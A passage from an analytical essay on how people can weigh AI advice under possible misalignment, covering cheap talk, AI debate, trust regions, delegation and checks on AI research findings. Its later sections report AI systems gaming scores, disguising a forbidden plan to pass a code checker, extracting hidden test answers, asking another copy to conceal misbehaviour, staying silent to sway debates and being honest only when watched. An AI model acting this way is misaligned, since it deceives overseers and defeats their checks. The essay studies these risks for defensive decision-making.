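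Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for three small tables of payoffs, with up to six systems. The user never did worse than the theory guarantees, though she sometimes did no better. In most cases, she did significantly better with two systems than with one. The researchers did not test conversations between language models, and they assumed that the user understood every system's rule and drew the right conclusions. They say that models of cheap talk may become more relevant as AI agents retain more information and change over time, because such agents are less like speakers bound to a rule.

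### AI debate

The systems in that model have a stake in what the user does, whereas systems in AI debate are rewarded for winning an argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). As Collina and colleagues describe it, two systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a human picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, and the hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

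Debate may help someone judge a claim they could not check alone. Suppose an AI system reports the result of a 1,024-step calculation, and a developer has time to check only one step. A rival system says the result is wrong. The first system must state the value it reached halfway through. If the rival disputes that value, they look for the error in the first half, and otherwise in the second. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds one step is left for the developer to check. If the result is wrong, a rival that can do the calculation will lead her to a false step. If the result is right, an honest system can defend every value it states, and the rival ends up disputing a correct step.

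Few research findings divide so neatly. A debater may present an argument so tangled that its opponent is sure there is a mistake but cannot find it. In *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2024) and *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras study when an honest debater can still win. According to Collina and colleagues, they examine which problems allow this when the honest debater has limited computing power and the judge can consult human judgment only a limited number of times. Such results show what is possible for well-defined problems, but not how well people or weaker AI systems would judge an ordinary research dispute.

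The principal can treat the verdict as new evidence whose accuracy depends on the judge. In the running case, where her prior is 0.3, a verdict in favour of the proposal should persuade her only if the judge is right more than 70% of the time, both when the proposal is good and when it is bad. If a bad proposal loses four times what a good one gains, the judge must be right more than 90% of the time. Long debates make this harder if the judge has to rule at every stage. A judge who is right 95% of the time at each of ten stages makes no errors in only about 60% of debates.

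Shared training weakens debate even when the judge is perfect, because she hears only the objections that somebody raises. Suppose two systems examine the proposal, each misses half of all flaws, and the judge upholds every sound objection and no others. If the systems miss flaws independently, a bad proposal survives a quarter of the time, so a proposal that survives is good with probability 0.63. If they were trained alike and miss the same flaws, a bad proposal survives half the time, and the probability falls to 0.46. The developer should accept the proposal in the first case and reject it in the second, but the two debates could look the same to her.

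Collusion seems unlikely if the debaters care only about winning, but they may also care about what the developer does afterwards, as Collina and colleagues assume. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each debater, and both also gain *v* if the developer adopts the method. A debater that sees a fatal flaw can expose it and gain 1, or keep quiet, lose the debate and gain *v*. If *v* is greater than 1, it keeps quiet, even without any agreement with its opponent. The developer can set the reward for winning, but she may not know *v*. A debater with a known interest in the method's rejection would be a better opponent, because exposing the flaw would both win it the debate and serve that interest.

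## Limit how far one report can move a decision

In the running case, the principal had to know what a misaligned speaker would say. A "reject" is close to decisive if such a speaker always says "accept", but it may give her no information if the speaker says the opposite of what its evidence shows. A developer who has tested an AI system may have a fair estimate of *c* and still not know what the system would say if it were misaligned. A system that failed to learn the right aim might flatter the developer, favour its own proposals, or do something nobody has thought of.

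Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out how a principal in this position should use a report.

### Planning for the worst case

In their model, the speaker reports a probability, such as a 0.9 chance that a training method is sound. An aligned speaker reports the probability that its evidence supports, and a misaligned one can report anything. The principal chooses a response to every possible report and values each plan at

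*c* × (her average payoff if the speaker is honest) + (1 − *c*) × (the lowest average payoff any misaligned speaker could cause)

She then picks the plan with the highest value. (Dworczak and Smolin write α for *c*.) She uses the second term because she cannot rule out any output, and a plan that limits the damage from the most harmful reports also limits the damage from all the others. The term does not mean that she thinks misaligned systems are trying to hurt her.

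Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal plan amounts to choosing a *trust region*. On a true-or-false question, this is a range of probabilities that includes the decision-maker's prior. She takes a report inside the range at face value and treats one outside it as if it were at the nearest edge. If more than two answers are possible, she responds to a report outside the region by acting on the belief within it that would lead her to the best action if the report were true.

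### A worked trust region

Suppose a developer must decide what share of her budget to move to a new training method. She should move all of it if the method is sound and none if it isn't. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share she moves and the right share, so her best choice is to move a share equal to the probability that the method is sound. Her prior is 0.5, and an AI system that advises her has evidence that is equally likely to support any probability from 0 to 1. Without advice, she moves half the budget and loses 0.25. If she knew that the system was honest, she would move a share equal to the probability it reported and lose 0.167 on average.

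By symmetry, her trust region runs from some *m* to 1 − *m*. To do the most harm, a misaligned system whose evidence suggests that the method is sound reports *m* or less, and one whose evidence suggests the opposite reports 1 − *m* or more. Reports below *m* therefore come from two sources:

- aligned systems whose evidence supports a probability below *m*, and *m*/2 on average
- misaligned systems whose evidence supports a probability above 1/2, and 3/4 on average.

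At the best *m*, the average probability behind all these reports is *m* itself:

[*c* × *m* × *m*/2 + (1 − *c*) × ½ × ¾] / [*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × ½] = *m*

Multiplying out gives

4*cm*² + 4(1 − *c*)*m* − 3(1 − *c*) = 0

The table shows the resulting region and the developer's average loss if misaligned systems do as much harm as they can. The last column shows how much of the benefit of an honest system's advice she keeps when she limits its influence this way.

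| Chance *c* that the system is aligned | Trust region | Worst-case loss with the region | Worst-case loss if she takes every report at face value | Share of an honest system's benefit she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 only | 0.250 | 0.458 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.233 | 0.313 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.203 | 0.225 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.172 | 0.173 | over 99% |

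At *c* = 0.75, a developer who believes every report can do worse than one who ignores them all. The trust region lets a developer gain something from the system despite a one-in-four chance that she is wrong to trust it.

### Why extreme reports count no more than the edge

A report of 0.95 should move her no further than a report of 0.64, because misaligned systems have the most to gain from extreme reports. With *c* = 0.75 again, for every 100 aligned systems that report 0.7 in equilibrium, about 15 misaligned ones do too. For a report of 0.9 there are about 67, and for a report of 1 about 92. The evidence these misaligned systems have supports a probability of only 0.25 on average. For each of these reports, the average probability across both kinds of system is therefore 0.64, because the aligned systems' greater confidence is offset by the larger number of misaligned ones.

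Given these proportions, the developer's best response to any report above 0.64 is to treat it as 0.64, so she does not need to bind herself to the responses she plans in advance. In Sobel and Crawford's model, a known bias makes all reports vague, whereas here moderate reports can be exact and only extreme ones lose their detail.

Dworczak and Smolin apply the model to a doctor who decides whether a patient needs further tests, using her own interview and an AI system's reading of the X-ray. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, each is equally likely to support any probability of illness, and both kinds of error are equally costly, her trust region is the one in the table. Suppose *c* is 0.75, the interview suggests a 0.2 chance of illness and the system reports 0.95. If she takes the report at face value, the combined probability is 0.83 and she orders the tests. If she caps the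 report at 0.64, the combined probability is 0.31 and she does not. With that cap, no report can lead her to order tests unless her own estimate is at least 0.36.

The region shifts a little with the stakes. If the doctor cares more about finding illness, she should trust high reports more and low ones less. She would probably test a patient with a high report anyway, so more precise information would change her decision less. Even when testing a sick patient is worth three times as much as sparing a healthy one, the region at *c* = 0.9 moves only from 0.238–0.762 to 0.244–0.769.

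In this model, the doctor also gains nothing by telling the system what she learned in the interview. A misaligned system could use that information to choose a more harmful report, so she should combine the interview and the report herself.

### Why the answer may depend on the number of possibilities

At *c* = 0.5, the trust region shrinks to the prior. A misaligned speaker can then cancel out an aligned one by reporting 0.1 when its evidence supports 0.9, and 0.9 when its evidence supports 0.1. Half of the reports of 0.9 then come from speakers whose evidence supports 0.1, so a report of 0.9 leaves the principal at 0.5. If *c* is below one half, a misaligned speaker has to tell the truth sometimes, because otherwise the principal could learn from its reports by reversing them. In both cases, she cannot count on learning anything about a true-or-false question, however good the speaker's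 evidence is.

A lower *c* can be enough when there are more possible answers. Suppose a failure has one cause among ten equally likely components, and the developer has time to inspect one. An AI system that knows the answer names a component, and *c* is only 0.2. Even if a misaligned system never names the right one, she finds the fault 20% of the time by inspecting the component it names, compared with 10% if she chooses for herself. A misaligned system does not lie often enough to make each of the nine wrong answers as common as the right one. With only two components, a system with the same *c* would be useless to her.

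Dworczak and Smolin assume that any change in the principal's belief is useful to her, and prove that the minimum *c* lies between 1/*N* and 1/2, where *N* is the number of possible truths. The minimum falls to 1/*N* if the speaker's evidence distinguishes the possibilities well enough, as it does here. But even with many possibilities, *c* must exceed 1/2 if the speaker's possible beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around the prior, because a misaligned speaker can then always report the opposite belief.

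A developer who distrusts a system may therefore learn more by asking which of ten components failed than by asking whether a particular one did. The answer is still probably wrong when *c* is 0.2, so it mainly helps the developer decide where to look first.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Clipping does not help a principal who has only two options and no evidence of her own. If she would accept at any probability above 0.5, she still accepts after a report of 0.9 is cut to 0.6. If any report would make her accept, a misaligned speaker can send that report whenever accepting would do the most harm. She then loses nothing more by following every other report too. Dworczak and Smolin find that in almost all such cases she should follow either all of the speaker's reports or none.

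Let *G* be the average gain from accepting the proposals that the speaker's evidence favours, and *Z* the average loss from accepting those it does not, both averaged over all proposals. The principal should follow the speaker only if

*c* > (the larger of *G* and *Z*) / (*G* + *Z*)

In the running case, *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9. Of 1,000 proposals, the evidence favours 340, of which 270 are good and 70 bad, so accepting them gains a net 200. The evidence counts against the other 660, of which 30 are good and 630 bad, so accepting them would lose a net 600. The threshold is 600/800, or 0.75, the same as for a speaker who might be an opponent, because an opponent is the worst kind of misaligned speaker in this case.

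If accepting a bad proposal loses twice as much as accepting a good one gains, the threshold rises to 0.90. It would be 0.89 if the principal knew that misaligned speakers always say "accept". The two thresholds are close because she now mainly fears being talked into a bad proposal, and both kinds of misaligned speaker will try to do that.

The doctor also faces a yes-or-no choice, but the trust region works for her because she has her own evidence from interviewing patients. When an interview leaves her unsure, a clipped report can still change her decision.

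### Does caution waste good advice?

An honest speaker's extreme reports are often its most valuable, and the trust region discards part of the information in them. In the budget example, the developer therefore loses 37% of the benefit of honest advice at *c* = 0.75 and 11% at *c* = 0.9.

The waste is greater when she knows something about the speaker's interests and does not use it. Suppose that in the running case *c* is 0.5 and her prior is 0.6, so she would accept without advice. The worst-case rule requires *c* to be above 0.625, so she ignores the speaker. But if misaligned speakers always say "accept", she can safely believe every "reject", and ignoring those rejections loses her an average of 0.15 per proposal. Similarly, a patient who knows that her surgeon earns more by operating has no reason to act as if he might be biased in either direction.

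Dworczak and Smolin defend the worst-case rule for AI systems by arguing that misalignment can take several forms and that it is unclear what each would mean for the user's decision. They also point to medical practice, where hospitals mostly use imaging AI as a second reader or to decide which cases are urgent. In one mammography study they cite, incorrect AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate. The argument about misalignment is convincing for a new system whose failures nobody has catalogued, but it weakens as developers learn how such systems fail.

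The rule also gives some protection against a wrong estimate of *c*. If the developer uses the region for *c* = 0.9 when the true value is 0.75, her worst-case loss is 0.244, still slightly lower than if she ignored the system. But if the true value is 0.6, her worst-case loss rises to 0.285.

A decision-maker can recover some of the value lost by clipping extreme reports if she also checks them. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an organisation fix the range in advance and send any recommendation outside it for further tests, a second reading or human approval. An honest system's strongest findings would then take longer to influence the decision, but they could still be used. This is practical only if the organisation has the resources to check the few reports that fall outside the range.

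### Handing over the decision

A principal who knows the speaker's bias may do better to let the speaker decide than to ask for a report. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that she prefers delegation to cheap talk as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the earlier example with *b* = 0.12, the developer's loss is 0.014 under delegation and 0.035 under the best cheap talk, because the vagueness that bias causes in reports hurts her more than a biased decision does.

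In that example, delegation is better than cheap talk whenever *b* is small enough to allow any informative talk, and better than deciding alone until *b* reaches about 0.29. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. If she can overrule the speaker, he has to consider what she will approve as well as what he knows.

A limit set in advance can work better than a veto. If the developer lets the system spend any share up to 0.88, her loss falls from 0.014 to 0.012. Like the upper edge of a trust region, the limit leaves moderate amounts unchanged and reduces larger ones to 0.88.

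All of this depends on knowing the bias. In the trust-region example, handing over the decision would amount to taking every report at face value, because a misaligned system could move the whole budget when it should move none. At *c* = 0.75, her worst-case loss would be 0.313, compared with 0.25 if she decided alone. Delegation also doesn't help her in the earlier yes-or-no decision, where the bias is known, because a speaker whose bias is within the limit for honesty already tells the truth, and one whose bias is above it would accept everything.

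Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out another exception. Advice can be better than delegation if the size of the conflict depends on facts that only the speaker knows. They tested this at the University of Amsterdam with 466 participants, who played managers and workers. The worker knew which of three projects was best. Usually both wanted the same one, but in one situation the first project paid the manager 120 points, the second 80 and the third 10, while the worker earned most from the third.

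A manager who delegated could forbid some of the projects. In theory, she should allow all three if her interests and the worker's agree 75% of the time, forbid the third at 60%, and allow only the first at 40%. When the researchers required delegation, managers set tighter limits as agreement fell. They allowed all three projects in 66% of cases at 75% agreement, 14% at 60% and 13% at 40%, while the share who left the worker no choice rose from 5% to 23% and then 42%. At 40% agreement, most managers still gave workers more freedom than they should have in theory.

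When managers could choose between delegating a decision to workers and asking them for advice, their choice showed no clear relation to how closely their interests matched the workers', and many preferred to keep control. Keeping control did less harm than it might have, because workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted.

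### Limiting what an AI system sees and how often it acts

An organisation may be unable to review each of the many decisions it lets an AI system make, but it can limit the system's data and how many times the system acts. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study both limits in *Friend or Foe*. In their example, a treatment is worth 1 if it helps a patient and −1 if it does not, and it would help 4/9 of the patients in a group. The system chooses whom to treat, and the organisation sets a quota.

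Suppose the quota is 4/9 of the group and there is no limit on what the data can reveal. In the best case, an aligned system treats exactly the patients who will benefit, for an average payoff of 4/9. In the worst case, a misaligned system treats only patients who will not benefit, for −4/9. An organisation that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 values this arrangement at −1/9, so it should not use the system. (The weight is not simply the chance of misalignment, because the best and worst cases also differ in how the data turn out.)

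A smaller quota reduces the possible gain and the possible harm by the same amount, so it limits how much is at risk without making the risk more worthwhile. Lin and Liu's employers gained from a limit on the number of passes because the school preferred to place able students. A system may have the opposite preference, in which case it would fill any quota with the wrong patients.

Limits on the data can improve the trade-off. Suppose the data might identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can never single out a group whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3. Suppose the organisation also lowers the quota to 1/6. In the best case, every treated patient benefits and the payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and the payoff is −1/18. With the same weights, the arrangement is worth 1/36, so the organisation should use the system.

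The best limits are one-sided. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the system should be allowed to learn who would clearly benefit, but not who would clearly be harmed. When the treatment is likely to help, the reverse applies. Fudenberg and Liang also find that an organisation should first rely on the system for groups in which the treatment is about as likely to help as not. If the success rates in three groups were 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a cautious organisation would start with the first group, then add the second and then the third as it became willing to accept more risk.

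These limits may be hard to set in practice. The same medical record can show both who will benefit and who will be harmed, and a capable system may infer more from it than the organisation expected. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the organisation can choose any bounds on what the data reveal, and leave open how to derive them from real data. They also consider only systems that are fully aligned or fully opposed, and organisations that cannot learn from earlier results.

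### Weighing accuracy against values

People often let others decide for them despite some difference in values. For example, an investor may pay an adviser whose fees she dislikes, because he knows far more than she does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares three features of whoever is given the decision: how accurate their beliefs are, how closely their values match those of the person delegating, and their *reach*, meaning the problems and options available to them.

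They find that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to a speaker only under very demanding conditions. Even if the speaker shares her values, she must defer to its estimates completely, so whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, she must also come to agree with its preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less.

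In the first example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can find out one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted what she wants, letting him decide would give her 2.33 on average. But he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so she would get only 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33 and his bias lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide herself.

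In another example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. The average is negative, so Alice leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can again rule out one value, but he values each amount by its square root, so losing 400 counts as −20 for him and gaining 225 as 15. Large losses therefore matter less to him than to her. If he rules out 25, for example, he opens the box, although she then loses 25 on average. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him for $50. Their scoring method seems to give the wrong answer here, because his choices bring her an average of only about $23 before the fee. Bob can be useful to her despite his different values, but she should hire him only if he charges less than that.

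The options a person has access to can matter even if two people have the same beliefs and values. Suppose Alice is given one of three boxes at random, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and can open it or leave it closed for 0. She averages 0.67, because she leaves the last one closed. If Bob's random box could also be one worth 2.5 or 5, he averages 1.9, and Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 for himself. An AI system that can run experiments she can't may be worth using for the same reason. But access to more options can also give a misaligned system more harmful options than she would ever have had.

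This approach uses averages instead of the worst case, so the principal has to assign probabilities to what the speaker might want. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but they warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

### Matching the rule to what the principal knows

The choice among these rules depends mainly on what the principal knows about the speaker, and partly on the kind of decision she faces.

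| What the principal knows | Suitable rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's bias, which is small relative to her uncertainty, in a decision about an amount | Let the speaker decide, up to a ceiling | At *b* = 0.12 she loses 0.012, against 0.035 from cheap talk |
| The chance *c* of alignment, and what a misaligned speaker wants | Use Bayes' rule, and give more weight to statements against interest | If misaligned speakers always say "accept", she acts on "accept" when *c* is above 0.67 |
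| Only *c*, when she is choosing an amount or has evidence of her own | Use a trust region | At *c* = 0.9 she treats a report of 0.95 as 0.76 |
| Only *c*, in a yes-or-no decision without evidence of her own | Follow all of the speaker's reports or none | In the running case she follows them when *c* is above 0.75 |
| Only that *c* is one half or less, on a true-or-false question | Ignore the report unless she can check it | At *c* = 0.5 the trust region contains only her prior |
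| Too little to judge each decision, but she controls the system's data and quota | Limit both, starting where the action is about as likely to help as not | With a success rate of 4/9, limits on both turn a value of −1/9 into 1/36 |
| Rough probabilities for the speaker's values, accuracy and reach | Compare her average result with and without the speaker | Alice keeps the first box, because Bob's choices would bring her 1.92 instead of 2 |

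## Judge an AI system's research findings that cannot be checked

Most of the rules for using a report require an estimate of *c*, the chance that the speaker is aligned. A patient can start estimating it for her surgeon by asking who pays him, and for what. An AI system earns no fees, so a developer first has to decide what it would mean for the system to have interests.

Hila's idea of a trained disposition is enough to define an AI system's interests here. They are whatever its training has made it tend to bring about, whether or not it feels anything. For example, if training rewarded high test scores, the system may tend to raise its score by any means available, and that tendency can distort its reports much as a fee can distort a surgeon's advice.

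Such an interest biases the system's errors in one direction. If a system's mistakes go against its interest as often as they serve it, its evidence is poor and the developer should lower *q*, the chance that the evidence is right. If the mistakes nearly always lead to a higher score or a more satisfied user, she should lower *c* as well. The two problems need different remedies, because more computing time may improve poor evidence but may only make a misaligned system more persuasive.

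### Four ways to check a finding

How much the developer depends on the system's interests varies with how she could check what it found.

| How she can check | Example | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem with a proof that a computer can check | That the formal version means the same as the written one |
| Replication, at a cost | A training method that raises a model's benchmark scores | Every result she has no time to repeat |
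| Later events only | A claim that a model will stay honest through further training | The whole claim, until the events occur |
| No practical way | A claim that a method has no serious flaw | The judgement behind the search |

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had produced most of the work. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.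 OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit. The three withdrawals are weak evidence about the error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version.

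Only an expert who takes the time to read those results can check them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some manuscripts were so badly written that specialists gave up on them. The proof in such a manuscript is unverifiable in practice, even though every step is on the page.

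Formal proof has limits too. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who believed the written proof because of the Lean version was trusting a proof that no computer had checked.

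A Lean version can also take much more work than the original. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep earlier result. The Lean library did not contain that result, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it from first principles.

### Two rejected studies

No computer can check the answer to an open-ended research question in this way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model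 use and a further budget for experiments.

The agents completed all the engineering without help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent with the lower score considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, based on small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

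Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' records and code for *reward hacking*, meaning trying to get a good grade by deception instead of good work, and found no significant cases. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the tests failed. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and each time the main agent caught it. This suggests that *q* was the main problem, not *c*. Some of the collaborators disagreed, and thought settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The set-up may also have encouraged it, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to say they did not know.

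Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. The core research team also says it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which gives the team a stake in the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

### Research that a computer can score

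AI systems have done better when a computer could score their findings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct ten known faults in smaller language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and hiding uncertainty.

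For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, then used the method to train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks without showing the agent the test questions. It also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

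For all ten faults, the method with the best score also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the AI system because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI system's score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

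A developer could repeat any one of these training runs in half an hour. Repeating all 1,601 would take about 800 hours of processor time, not counting scoring, so she would have to check a sample and rely on the system's reports for the rest.

The reports were mostly honest, as far as anyone could tell. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved its code. They report none of the methods from these 39 cases as findings.

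But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the code and confirmed suspected cheating. A checker with the same training as the researcher may miss the same things or share its motives, so it is better to treat 2.4% as a minimum. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Can training supply common interests?

Researchers and developers disagree about what could make an AI system's unverifiable findings credible. The most optimistic answer is that honesty training can give the system common interests with its developer, which would make its claims informative even when no one can check them. Anthropic's extensive alignment training of its models is partly based on this view. The experiment with automated researchers supports it, since training reduced deception and hidden uncertainty, among other faults. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed about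 2,400 training examples for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. These raised that version's score in a simulated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

These scores cover only the ten faults that the researchers chose to measure, and even those scores could be better. Nor has training made recent models dependable in every respect. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to deceive or to get around restrictions. Such attempts are a sign that the model's aims sometimes differed from its developer's. OpenAI's report of them is more credible than a favourable test result would have been, because it reflects badly on the company's own product.

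A more pessimistic answer starts from what training rewards. Training favours true findings if graders can tell which findings are true, and otherwise favours findings that look true. Suppose a system has found nothing. Graders give an honest admission of this a score of 0.3, and give a convincing false result 1 if they believe it and 0 if they detect that it is false. Training then favours the false result unless graders detect it at least 70% of the time. The system's interests would therefore match the developer's only on questions that are easy to grade.

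In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found strong evidence of an interest in scores. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

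METR estimated how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it left out the attempts that involved cheating. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. A developer who received the scores without the records could have overestimated the model's ability more than twentyfold.

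This evidence does not fit the pessimistic answer perfectly. The model cheated on METR's tasks, which have definite criteria for success. In the repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended study, where cheating should have been more likely, the same model registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. However, one run is weak evidence, and cheating is easier to recognise in a software test than in a research paper, where it may look like poor judgement.

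Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could mislead developers even if no AI system is trying to undermine it. Much alignment research is hard to supervise, so its results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident without good reason.

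### Can checks replace knowledge of motives?

Others conclude that nobody can know an AI system's motives well enough, so its credibility has to come from checks. One reason, according to METR, is that the usual tests before release cannot distinguish a well-aligned model from a misaligned one that is good at avoiding detection, since both could have a clean record. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell them apart. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's faults somewhat reassuring because they were easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

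Many mathematicians take a similar position on OpenAI's manuscripts. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said the company should have announced the ones with Lean proofs first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also relied on checks in their experiment, using the operating system to keep the agents away from the hidden benchmark instead of trusting them not to look.

However, checks cover only some findings. A reader who ignored every result without a Lean version would discard about 58% of OpenAI's main results, although Sutherland expects most of them to be right or fixable. Checks also miss errors that the checker shares with the system. They are the safest basis for a large decision, but a developer who accepts only checked findings loses much of what she could learn from the system.

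### Does honesty carry over?

The optimistic view depends on whether a system that is honest on checkable questions is also honest on the others. A clean record is only limited evidence that it is. Suppose the developer starts with *c* at 0.6. Misaligned systems are either careless and slant their reports everywhere, or selective and slant them only where nobody can check. Enough truthful reports on checkable questions will rule out the careless systems but not the selective ones.

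| Chance that the system is careless | Chance that it is selective | *c* after a long clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The developer can therefore use the record to decide how far to trust the system only if they know how common it is for systems to be honest only on questions that can be checked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that improvements carried over from the benchmarks used in the search to an unseen benchmark and to simulated conversations, but not when the agents had worked with only one benchmark. Training on varied questions therefore seems to matter. But graders could assess the answers in all of these tests, so the results show that honesty can spread from some checkable questions to others, and a system that is honest only on checkable questions would also have passed.

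METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation itself, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a system is honest only when it expects to be checked. A developer could test for this directly by asking questions that she can answer but that the system has reason to think nobody can. Unpublished research is a good source of such questions because the system cannot look up the findings. Kirgis and colleagues used such questions but told the agents that they would be graded, partly because they think hiding an evaluation from capable models is becoming infeasible. If they are right, this test will become less useful as systems improve.

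### A report of "no serious flaw"

Suppose an AI system spends a week testing a new training method and reports that it found no serious flaw. As in the running case, the developer thinks the method has a 0.3 chance of being sound, and she would lose as much by adopting a flawed method as she would gain by adopting a sound one.

If the system reported a flaw, she could ask for a demonstration and check it, so false alarms are not a danger here. The danger is that the system missed a flaw or hid one. For this case, let *q* be the chance that an honest search would find a serious flaw if the method had one. A sound method always leads to "no serious flaw". A flawed method leads to the same report unless the system is aligned and its search succeeds, so the probability is 1 − *cq*. The developer's posterior is

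0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − *cq*))

and it exceeds one half, the threshold for adopting the method, when *cq* is above 0.57. Only the product matters, so a weak search does as much damage as a doubtful motive.

She next considers whether the report helps bring about any outcome the system may tend to favour. A system inclined to please her, to finish early or to get methods adopted would report no serious flaw even if it had found one. The report is therefore not a statement against interest, so she can't ignore *c*.

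She estimates that *c* is between 0.7 and 0.95. The low rate of detected cheating in Anthropic's experiment supports the upper part of this range, and METR's findings support the lower part. Neither study measured how often systems hide flaws, so the range is largely a judgement. For *q* she chooses 0.3 to 0.8. She starts low because the agent that declared a detector impossible had also searched, found nothing and drawn too strong a conclusion.

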